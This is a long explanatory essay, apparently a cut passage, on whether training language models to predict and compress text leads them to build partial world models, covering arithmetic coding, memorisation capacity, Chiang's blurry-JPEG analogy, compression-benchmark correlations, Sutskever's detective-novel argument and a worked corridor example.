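# Can compressing text give a language model a partial model of the world, and what does the Turing test show about it?

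## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. To write a reply, the program uses these probabilities to pick the next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

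People who study language models disagree about what the models learn from training. Predicting text well is mathematically the same task as compressing it into few bits. One side argues that compressing text about the world well requires a model to represent part of that world. The other side holds that the model has learned only which symbols go with which. The dispute is about representation and understanding, not about whether a model has conscious experience.

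Most English speakers would complete the sentence "She let go of the glass and it ..." with "fell" or "shattered". To do so, they take "it" to mean the glass rather than the woman, assume that the glass was in her hand, and rely on knowing that unsupported things drop. A language model also gives "fell" a high probability. It could produce that word because something inside it corresponds to the hand, the glass and the drop, or only because "let go of" and "fell" often appeared close together in its training text.

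### How developers make a language model

Text has to be converted to numbers before a network can process it. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, describes the usual method. An algorithm builds a vocabulary of frequent character sequences, called tokens, and splits all text into them. Common words get their own token, and rare words are split into several. The sentence about the glass is about eight tokens, one per word. Vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, though some are now larger.

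Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes that list, mixing in information from earlier tokens, so the final numbers at "it" can depend on "glass" and "let go". The weights are the numbers that govern this computation. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed when people use the model. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but ends with very different ones.

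So if a model represents anything like the scene with the glass, general regularities, such as that unsupported things fall, would have to be in its weights, and the fact that nobody is holding this glass any more in its activations.

The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 379 billion weights. This technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents every stage of training. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which Kimi (2026) describes as a first for an open model, one whose weights anyone can download.

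Pretraining gives the weights most of their content. The training program feeds the network a passage from a huge collection of text, and at each position the network assigns probabilities to the next token. Suppose the next token is "fell" and the network gave it a probability of only 5 percent. The program works out how each weight contributed to that probability and adjusts all the weights slightly to raise it. No human has to mark the answers, because the correct next token is already in the text. The K2 Team repeated this over 15.1 trillion tokens for its largest model.

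Pretraining produces a base model, which behaves in ways that seem odd to people used to chatbots. For a column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model. GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented clause about "the first president ever to resign under fire" instead of answering. In ordinary documents, a question is often followed by more prose on the same subject, and GPT-2 produced text of that kind.

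Developers turn a base model into an assistant through several kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token prediction on examples of instructions paired with good responses. OpenAI's early InstructGPT used about 13,000 such examples written by people. In training on human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request. Developers train a second network to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model's weights so that answers the second network scores highly become more probable.

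Another kind of training uses tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, logic and programming. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model for five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy interacted with an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and the team then merged the copies into one set of weights.

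This changes what counts as correct in training. In pretraining, "fell" is correct because it was the next word in some document. In a physics exercise that asks when the glass reaches the floor, a solution with the wrong number fails even if it reads exactly like a textbook.

### Why the strongest models are poor evidence on this question

The leading models of 2026 were trained in all these ways, and also on images. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts and captions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same ranges for text and images, lists no audio or video, and mentions preference data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's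 *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining followed by post-training, and paid workers who choose the answers they prefer.

Suppose GPT-6 Astra completes the sentence about the glass and then correctly explains how the outcome changes over a carpet. That ability may come from text, but it may just as well come from photographs of broken glasses, graded physics problems, or raters who marked down silly answers. The performance is evidence of what all of the model's training together can produce, but it does not show how much compressing text contributed.

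Using the base model of a current system does not fully solve the problem either. The K2 Team's pretraining data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that software generated for training, and the released collections contain examples of worked reasoning, planning, games and instruction following. A new model can therefore learn from its pretraining text some of what earlier models learned in later training.

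People disagree about how much the later stages of training add. Piper holds that almost all the intelligent behaviour people observe comes from work done after the next-token predictor exists. A reader replied under her column in The Argument that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions and that nearly all the information is already in the base model. The K2 Team also credits pretraining with most of what its model knows, which supports the reader on knowledge. Piper's GPT-2 example shows that a base model behaves quite differently from an assistant, but it compares a small, old model with large, new ones, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference is due to fine-tuning.

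Small models trained on one kind of sequence avoid the difficulty. The best-known is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and co-workers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without pictures, human raters or written rules. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the network developed an internal representation of the board from this training alone, and that its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation.

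Othello is a cleaner case than ordinary language because the moves determine the position of every disc. The sentence about the glass does not specify the floor, the height or even the planet, and people also write fiction, mistakes and lies. Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of what the sequences describe. Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is needed to determine how far the same happens there.

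### The two claims, and the test that people bring to them

In its strongest short form, the claim for world models is that a network builds a partial model of the world to predict text well, because representing some of what text describes is more efficient than storing the text's surface patterns one by one. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) argues that predicting ordinary text can train a network on how situations develop because the text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Zhu adds that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long stretches of time.

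Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), defends the same side with an analogy. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person working out a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Likewise, next-token prediction shaped the network but doesn't describe the steps the network carries out. The analogy gives a reason not to infer simple internal workings from a simple training task, but finding out what those workings are requires examining the network.

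The opposing claim is that a system that has only ever had text can master every relation among symbols and still have no grasp of anything they refer to. It connects the word "glass" to "fell", "shards" and "broom", but never to an actual glass. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for this in 2020. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and argues that even a rich world model would not give the system meaning. On this view, meaning comes from a shared practice in which people give reasons and hold one another to them, and without such a practice, making an internal representation more detailed brings it no closer to meaning.

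Both sides also appeal to how well models converse. The standard reference point for this is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Much of the argument makes no progress because the two sides often answer different questions. The first is whether the model contains structure that mirrors the world. The second is whether that structure is about the world or only correlated with it. The third is whether conversation alone can reveal either of these things.

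Experiments can directly test whether a language model has internal structure that mirrors the world. *Beyond World Models* (2025) gives the common definition of a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) does not require the network to simulate the results of actions; a representation of the current state is enough. But it adds the requirement that a simple function be able to read that state from the network's activations, since a sufficiently complicated function could work out the state itself.

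For the glass, a researcher could collect thousands of sentences in which someone holds an object, sets it down or releases it, and check whether a small classifier can predict from the language model's activations which objects have lost their support. The researcher could then change the activations from "unsupported" to "supported" and check whether the model assigns "fell" a lower probability. A positive result would be evidence of a partial world model, which might represent whether a glass is supported but not how fast it falls.

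Li and colleagues point out that statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of geography and of some social facts. Finding such a map inside a network may show only that the map was in the data, so they count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input.

*Is the structure about the world?* Suppose the experiment with the glass succeeds, and a pattern of activations appears whenever a text describes an unsupported object. In such texts, "fell" and "dropped" are also likely to come soon. The pattern therefore tracks both a fact about objects and a fact about English, which coincide in most everyday sentences.

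Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why mirroring the world is not enough for a model to represent it. With enough freedom in the matching, almost any structure mirrors almost any other, so a match with the world can be a coincidence. It can also be a by-product of matching language, if patterns in language happen to match the world but only the match with language explains what the model does. Williams therefore requires that the system use its match with the world. For example, a rat's brain contains cells whose connections mirror the layout of its surroundings. In several models of how rats plan routes, the rat uses this match to find a short way to its goal, so the match helps explain why it gets there.

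A text-only model seems less able to represent real things, because its task seems to involve only words. To predict "fell", it has to be right about the document, even if no real glass exists. Williams considers this a serious but not fatal obstacle, and concludes that text-trained models could represent real things and that whether they do is an empirical question. *Asymmetric Communication* would reject this approach, because on its account meaning does not come from representation. Neither position disputes the measurements on Othello-GPT. Someone can accept all of them and still deny that a language model understands the word "glass".

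Conversation alone may not reveal whether a language model has a world model, because different mechanisms can produce the same replies. Li and colleagues give an example from tic-tac-toe. A programmer could write a table that lists every sequence of moves with the resulting board. The program would predict the board perfectly, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They therefore define a world model by what happens inside the network rather than by the accuracy of its predictions.

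Conversation still provides some evidence of understanding. An interrogator can move the scene to a space station, put a pillow under the glass or tie the glass to the woman's wrist, and a program that had only linked "let go of" with "fell" would soon give wrong answers. Each correct answer to a new variation rules out some of the cruder mechanisms. It is harder to say which mechanisms remain after a long run of correct answers, and whether all of them should count as understanding.

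## Prediction as compression, and what the weights keep

The argument for world models starts from the mathematical fact, accepted by both sides, that the loss that pretraining reduces is the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help. It is less certain what this implies about the inside of the network, partly because people use "compression" to mean both an archive that restores the whole text and the weights left after training.

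### Why the prediction loss is a number of bits

A code assigns a string of bits (0s and 1s) to every possible message. If the message "fell" gets the string 0, no other message's string can start with 0, because the receiver could not tell where one message ends and the next begins. The string 0 therefore uses up half of all possible strings. A two-bit string uses up a quarter, and an n-bit string uses up 1/2^n. These shares can add up to at most 1, so only a few messages can have short strings.

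A predictor's probabilities also add up to 1, so they can set each token's share of the strings. A token with probability p gets a share of p, which corresponds to a string of log2(1/p) bits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no code has a shorter average length when the probabilities are correct.

Suppose a text begins "She let go of the glass and" and continues with the four tokens "it fell and shattered". A model gives these tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 as they come up. Encoding them takes 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, or 7 bits in total. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the four, 1/128, and log2(128) is also 7. A program without a model, which treats all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary as equally likely, uses log2(50,000), or about 15.6 bits, for each token and about 62 bits for the four.

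The training loss is the same sum, averaged over the text. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the network gave to the actual next token and records −log p, which equals log(1/p). Most software uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, which only changes the unit. When the network gave "fell" a probability of 5 percent, the loss on that token was 4.3 bits. Training that raises the probability to 50 percent reduces the loss to 1 bit.

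The average loss is called cross-entropy, and it has two parts. One is the entropy of the text, the number of bits that even a perfect predictor would need, because a writer can usually continue in several ways. The other is the excess that comes from wrong probabilities, which is the only part that training can reduce.

### Turning probabilities into a file

Token probabilities are rarely powers of 1/2. A token with probability 0.3 takes 1.74 bits, but a string must have a whole number of digits. Rounding up at every token would waste a lot of space over a long text. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the whole text as one number between 0 and 1.

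The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each a piece as wide as its probability. Say "it" gets the piece from 0 to 1/2. The encoder keeps that piece, runs the network again with "it" added to the text, and divides the piece in the same way. "Fell" gets a quarter of it, from 1/8 to 1/4. "And" gets an eighth of that, from 1/8 to 9/64, and "shattered" gets the upper half of that, from 17/128 to 18/128. Every number in this last interval starts with 0.0010001 in binary, so the encoder writes 0010001 to the file, which is 7 bits, as calculated.

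The decoder has the same network. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 exactly as the encoder did, finds that the number in the file lies in the piece for "it", writes "it", feeds that word to the network and continues. Poor predictions make the intervals narrower and the file longer, but the decoder still recovers the text exactly.

With less convenient probabilities, some rounding remains at the end. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) encode the word "AIXI" with a three-letter alphabet. "A" has probability 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. After "A", the letter "I" has probability 0.6, which leaves 0.09 to 0.36. After all four letters, the interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. Its width corresponds to 5.7 bits, and the shortest binary string that stays inside it, 0101010, has 7 bits. Rounding adds less than 2 bits to the whole message,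 however long it is.

### How predictable English is

In 1951, Shannon measured how predictable English is by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. The person guessed each letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. An identical twin who guessed in the same order could reconstruct the passage from the list of numbers, which is easy to compress because most of them are 1. From how often each number occurred, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the guesser knows the preceding 100 letters, compared with 4.75 for letters and spaces chosen at random.

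*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) collects recent figures for how well programs compress text. On Wikipedia text, the common compression program gzip needs 2.58 bits per byte (in English, a byte is roughly a character), and networks like those behind language models need 0.85, even on modest hardware. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs 0.54 on excerpts from a large mixed collection. That is below Shannon's lower bound, but the comparison is loose because Shannon's text had no capitals, punctuation or computer code, and his guesser had far less text to go on.

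### What happens when the weights count

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech. They split the data into 2,048-byte pieces and passed each piece through a model and an arithmetic coder. For the photographs, they used greyscale patches and turned each pixel's brightness into a text character. The largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on websites, books and code.

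The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The PNG format is designed for images and FLAC for sound. The three conventional programs compressed the uncut data.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
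| Small network (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract lists compressed sizes of 43.4 and 16.4 percent of the originals, which are lower than those in its table.) The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of both.

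Delétang and colleagues explain the result by in-context learning, in which a large network adapts its predictions to the beginning of a piece of data while its weights stay fixed. As the network processes more of the piece, the remaining bytes take fewer bits to encode. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, and a network that picks this up within a few hundred bytes will save many bits without representing a dog or a tree. A short code therefore shows that the network has found regularities, but these may be very shallow, so the result doesn't establish that Chinchilla learned from text what photographs show.

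The last column of the table adds the size of the network, because a receiver without the weights cannot decode the file. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of Wikipedia being stored. The small network is the best compressor in the table by this measure. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has a best network size, which grows with the data.

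Statisticians have long chosen between explanations using minimum description length, which favors the explanation that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) describes reusable regularities as going into the model, while whatever is specific to one sample stays in the rest of the code. A rule that saves one bit on each of a million sentences is worth storing even if it takes a thousand bits.

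The sender can also avoid sending the weights if both sender and receiver start from the same untrained network and train it on the text as it goes through. The receiver decodes each passage and trains on it exactly as the sender did, so both have the same weights for the next one. The compressed size is then the length of the training program, which is short, plus the network's loss on each passage before training on it. Delétang and colleagues did not try this with their models because it takes too much computation. With this method, though, even a very large network can be a good compressor of its training text, provided that it learns quickly.

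### Good compressors that predict badly

The equivalence also seems to work in reverse. Any compressor can generate text if one gives a high probability to characters that hardly lengthen the compressed file when added to the text. Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip on a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords and got near-random characters, while Chinchilla continued the same passage in fluent sentences.

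Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, worked out when a good compressor can be turned into a good predictor. The condition is that the compressor preserves order, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, its code also comes first. Arithmetic coding has this property. An efficient order-preserving compressor whose expected code length is within δ bits of the theoretical minimum yields an efficient predictor whose expected loss on a complete text is also within δ bits of the minimum. Conversely, a predictor within δ bits of the minimum yields an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ + 2 bits of it.

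To get the probability of "fell" from a compressor, a program has to find what share of all bit strings decode to texts that begin with the passage so far followed by "fell". In an order-preserving code, these strings lie side by side, like dictionary words that begin with the same letters. The program can find the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the search range, and the distance between them gives the probability. Without order, the strings may be scattered among far more possibilities than any computer could check.

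Mazor, Morgan and Pass also proved that the condition is necessary if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on their existence. Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build a generator that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses.

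Suppose each file consists of 2,000 bits from such a generator, followed by the 1,000-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can keep only the seed, since the decoder can regenerate the rest from it. This shrinks the file to 1,000 bits, the best possible result. An efficient predictor that reads from left to right reaches the 2,000 generated bits first and can do no better than give each a probability of about 1/2. It therefore uses about 2,000 bits before it reaches the seed, so no efficient predictor comes close to matching the compressor. (The theorem concerns what happens as such files grow; the numbers here only illustrate it.) Mazor and colleagues show that if one-way functions did not exist, the condition on order could be dropped, with a small error.

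The direction that matters for language models, from prediction to compression, holds because every good predictor gives a good compressor. The example still matters for world models, because the seed was a simple hidden cause of everything in the file, and no efficient predictor can find it, even though finding it would have halved the code length. Training to predict rewards a network for representing the causes behind a text only where the network can work them out from the text with the computation it has.

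### The archive and the weights

People often call a language model a compressed copy of its training text. This is literally true of the model together with the arithmetic coder's output, which form a lossless archive of the text. The output works as a list of corrections, containing the bits needed to restore the actual words wherever the text departs from the model's predictions.

But ordinary training doesn't store the corrections. The program only computes how long they would be and uses that number to adjust the weights. A chatbot runs on the weights alone, and they keep only part of the information in the text.

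A language model's weights can hold only a small fraction of the information in its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The paper puts the text at around 7 terabytes, which looks too low. Badger and Neligeorge measured 3.9 bytes per token on ordinary web text. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take up almost 60 terabytes, more than 1,800 times the size of the weights.

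A lossless archive of that text would contain the model's weights and the corrections to its predictions. If the model compresses the text to 0.8 bits per byte, the corrections would take up about 6 terabytes, and the weights would be about half a percent of the archive.

### How much the weights memorise

File size is only an upper limit on how much information the weights hold, since many of the digits in a weight may do nothing. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information the weights store by training networks on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and each sequence 704. Because random data contain no regularities, a trained network that can encode one of these sequences in fewer than 704 bits must have stored part of it.

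The team trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights on datasets of increasing size and added up the savings. The total rose with the amount of data until it levelled off at a value proportional to the number of weights. For GPT-type networks, the family that ChatGPT grew out of, this limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

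At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes of information. That is about two thousandths of a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, while the corrections take about 3 bits per token. The K2 Team's largest model has 379 billion weights and a similar number of training tokens, so at the same rate it could hold about a tenth of a bit per token. Neither model could have stored more than a small part of its training text word for word.

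Estimates of this rate vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels in which the networks stored only about 0.8 bits per weight, and Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of around 2. These are amounts that networks did store, and the true limit may be higher because training may not find the best use of the weights. The conclusion about the Llama model holds whichever figure is right, since even at the full 32 bits per weight, it would have less than a fiftieth of a bit for each token.

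Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text, after removing duplicates. They counted as memorised only what a network encoded in fewer bits than a reference model that had learned from much more text, because predictable passages also take few bits to encode. While the dataset was within the networks' capacity, they mostly memorised it, and their predictions on new text did not improve. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, they memorised less of individual passages and predicted new text better. With enough data, the networks could complete passages from the training text no more often than passages they had never processed. One explanation the team offers is that a network that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them.

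This is good evidence that a shortage of space pushes a network from storing examples towards learning general patterns, but it doesn't show which patterns the network learns. Spelling, grammar and common phrases are general patterns that save bits on new text, and a network could learn many such patterns without representing who is holding the glass.

### Is a language model a blurry JPEG?

In a February 2023 essay for The New Yorker, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the Web, which is the best-known description of what remains after lossy compression. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by dropping detail. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises Chiang's argument that the model does not contain the exact words of the Web, so one cannot search it for an exact quotation. In Chiang's view, this loss makes the model's output look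 new and makes the model seem to generalise, without any real ability to reason or understand.

Chiang is right that the compression loses information, and the capacity measurements support this. His JPEG comparison also fits a familiar kind of error. When the weights have lost a detail, such as the year of a minor battle, the network still assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it produces a plausible wrong year. A JPEG likewise fills a damaged area with smooth colour instead of leaving a hole.

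However, *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a study of copyright and memorisation, points out that models compress some training data more than others. The code-length view explains why: storing a famous speech saves bits every time the speech appears in the training text, while storing a page that occurs once saves bits only once. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, so their results on web text give little evidence about passages that recur thousands of times.

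The comparison with JPEG works less well for what gets lost. JPEG's engineers chose to discard detail that human eyes barely notice, but nobody chooses what a language model discards. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats the training of language models as lossy compression and uses rate-distortion theory to describe it. This theory deals with the trade-off between how much information about the input an encoder keeps (the rate) and the resulting error (the distortion). In the version that applies here, the best encoder keeps only the information that helps predict a chosen target, which for a language model is the next token. A page later, the exact wording of a sentence about the glass may no longer help with prediction, but the fact that nobody is holding the glass still helps for as long as the text might mention it falling.

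Unlike a JPEG, which restores one photograph and doesn't help store another, a language model can compress text it was not trained on. The small network in Delétang and colleagues' experiment was trained on the first tenth of a billion-byte Wikipedia file, and it compressed the whole file to 17 percent of its size. A blurred copy of the first tenth could not have done that for the rest. A blurred page of sums would give wrong digits, whereas Morris and colleagues point out that a model can correctly answer a sum that was not in its training text, so a correct output is not necessarily memorized.

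*Representation in large language models* therefore rejects the argument that a model lacks understanding because it compresses text. It cites the observation that some theories of cognition describe the mind as doing something similar, turning input into lossy but useful representations for making predictions. On this view, compression may be how a network comes to form representations, so it can't count as an alternative to having them. Chiang's premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Compression doesn't show that a model does understand, either, because a lossy summary that helps prediction might consist entirely of facts about wording.

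### Compression and test scores

Several people have treated compression as a measure of intelligence. Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence in 1999, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the link between compression and learning in a 2023 talk. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked whether models that compress better also score better on tests.

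The study tested 31 public models from different organisations on 12 benchmarks in three areas: general knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area it used about 100 million characters of matching text (web pages, program code and mathematics papers), as recent as possible so that the models would not have trained on it. It measured compression in bits per character, because models split text into tokens differently. It included only base models, because a fine-tuned model no longer compresses arbitrary text well.

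The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a downward-sloping line. Scores typically differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points. Models with quite different architectures fitted the same line, so the result is not limited to one family of networks.

The relation between compression and test scores was much weaker when Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or general-knowledge scores with compression of program code. So a model's compression of one kind of text is a poor guide to its abilities with another. Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. The team found signs that these models had trained on questions from the benchmarks, and excluded the models from the calculation. A high score can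 evidently come from something other than better compression of the subject.

We could not learn what is inside the models from even a perfect correlation. Larger networks trained on more data tend to improve on both measures, and Huang and colleagues compared finished models instead of changing compression while holding size and data fixed. The relation would fit with compression producing ability, but also with scale producing both.

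Code length is also a total, so it doesn't show where the savings came from. A good model needs about 3,000 bits to encode a thousand tokens of ordinary text. Suppose five of those tokens depend on where some object is, and a network that tracks the object saves 2 bits on each, for a total of 10 bits, or about a third of one percent. Another network could save the same 10 bits by predicting commas slightly better. Both networks would have the same number of bits per character, but only the first would have a partial world model.

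## The argument from compression to a partial world model

The argument that text-trained networks come to model the world has five steps:

1. Training a network to predict text shortens the code length of that text.
2. The weights are too small to store the text word for word, so most of the saving has to come from regularities that many passages share.
3. The world shapes the text, because what people write depends partly on how things are.
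4. Tracking the state of that world is often the cheapest way to predict the text.
5. So training tends to produce networks that track part of the state of the world.

The first step follows from the equivalence of prediction and compression, and measurements of how much weights can hold support the second. Most of the disagreement is about whether tracking the world is the most compact way to predict text. The argument is also qualified by "often" and "tends", so it gives a reason to expect tracking but does not prove it. The strength of that reason depends on how many bits tracking saves in a given kind of text and on what else could save the same bits.

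### Sutskever's detective story

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), he described a mystery novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next word is the culprit's name. A system that predicts text very well might narrow the choice to two or three names. Sutskever argued that it could not do this without going deep into the meaning of the novel. He added that understanding is a nebulous concept, but how well a network predicts the next word is easy to measure.

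He told the story again in March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4, to Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world". In his view, a network that compresses text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it, including people's motives and situations, and this representation gets sharper as the network's predictions improve. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he answered the objection that this is only statistics by saying that a network has to understand what in the world creates the statistics in order to compress them.

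Suppose the novel has eight suspects who all seem equally likely. Encoding the culprit's name then takes log2(8), or 3 bits. A network that narrows the choice to two needs 1 bit, and one that solves the case needs almost none. But a novel of 100,000 tokens takes around 300,000 bits to encode, so solving the mystery reduces the total by only a thousandth of a percent. If the solution helped predict only the last page, it would barely affect training. The argument therefore requires the same information to improve predictions throughout the book. It probably does, because who was in the library and who is lying also affect the alibis, the arguments and the detective's questions.

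Another weakness of the story is that a predictor could beat chance at naming the culprit without following the plot. It could have learned that the culprit in a detective novel is seldom the first suspect, and if the novel is famous, reviews in the training text may name the culprit. If a network named the right culprit in many new novels, that would be strong evidence that it follows the plot. Whether training leads to that ability or teaches only the conventions of the genre is a separate question.

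### What it is worth to know the position

In a simple enough world, we can calculate exactly what tracking saves. One such world is a corridor of five cells in a row, with a wall at each end. Someone walks up and down it, reporting only whether each move is "left" or "right". A coin toss decides the direction in the three middle cells, but in an end cell the walker has to turn back. A network trains on these reports alone.

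Over a long walk, the walker spends an eighth of the time in each end cell and a quarter in each middle cell. Left and right are equally common overall, so a predictor that ignores the history needs 1 bit per move.

A predictor that uses only the last move does slightly better. After a move to the right, the walker cannot be in the leftmost cell and is equally likely to be in any of the other four. From the rightmost cell, the next move must be left, and from the other three, left and right are equally likely. The probability that the next move is left is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, and the probability that it is right is 3/8. The average code length is 5/8 × log2(8/5) + 3/8 × log2(8/3), or about 0.954 bits per move.

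A predictor that tracks the walker's position uses 1 bit per move in the middle cells and none in the end cells, where only one move is possible. The walker is in a middle cell three quarters of the time, so the average is 0.75 bits per move.

| What the predictor uses | Bits per move | Bits per 1,000 moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1,000 |
| The last move | 0.954 | 954 |
| The last three moves | 0.934 | 934 |
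| The position | 0.75 | 750 |

The reports never include the position, but a predictor can compute it. The moves "right, right, left, right, right, right" leave the walker four cells to the right of the start, which is only possible if the walk began in the leftmost cell and has reached the rightmost. From then on, adding 1 for every "right" and subtracting 1 for every "left" gives the position. By contrast, no efficient predictor could recover the hidden seed in the cryptographic example.

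Keeping count takes five states and one rule for updating them. Remembering more of the recent moves is a poor substitute. Each additional move doubles the number of possible sequences, so a table of the last 20 moves could have up to about a million entries. The table still could not locate a walker who had not crossed the whole corridor within those 20 moves.

A model of the position therefore saves 0.204 bits per move compared with the last-move rule, or 204 bits over a thousand moves. If the counter took 100 bits more to describe than that rule, the savings would make up the difference after about 490 moves.

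Now suppose the walls are green. The reports never mention the colour, and the walker would move in the same way between red walls, so knowing the colour doesn't shorten the code. Knowing how wide the cells are or why the person is walking doesn't shorten it either. Training on these reports therefore favours representing the position, but nothing else about the corridor. The result would be a partial world model, and we can work out from the code lengths which part of the world it should cover.

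### Training does not charge for the size of the model

Minimum description length counts the size of the model as well as the data, so it favours the counter over a table with a million entries. Ordinary training counts only the prediction error. The developers fix the size of the network beforehand, and training does not penalise a network with billions of weights for finding a needlessly complex solution.

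In reply, Sutskever argued in an August 2023 talk, reported by The Decoder, that large networks trained in the usual way approximate the ideal compressor. That compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data, whose length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. His argument is too strong as a general claim, because the files with a hidden seed are counterexamples.

A better reply is that slow learning uses more bits, as it does when sender and receiver train the same network as they go. A sequence of 20 moves has to appear in the text before a table can predict what follows it, and until then the next move takes the full number of bits to encode. The counter works immediately, even on sequences that have never occurred. The storage limit that Morris and colleagues measured adds to the counter's advantage, since a table that grows with the text eventually fills the weights.

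So "cheapest" in the argument has to mean easiest to learn from examples with the computation available. The easiest description to learn will often also be the shortest, but training doesn't guarantee that.

### Shortcuts

In the corridor, the last-move rule captures less than a fifth of the available saving, so training can still improve compression a lot by going beyond that rule. In ordinary text, though, a shortcut may capture nearly all of the saving. If "let go of" correctly predicts "fell" in 99 cases out of 100, tracking whether something supports the glass helps only in the remaining case.

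A model can predict perfectly without having the right internal structure. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) recall that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy accurately predicted what people on Earth would observe, but wrongly implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. They study belief states. A belief state is a summary of the past that is as good for predicting the entire future as the past itself. The walker's position, once known, is a belief state because nothing else in the earlier reports helps to predict what comes next.

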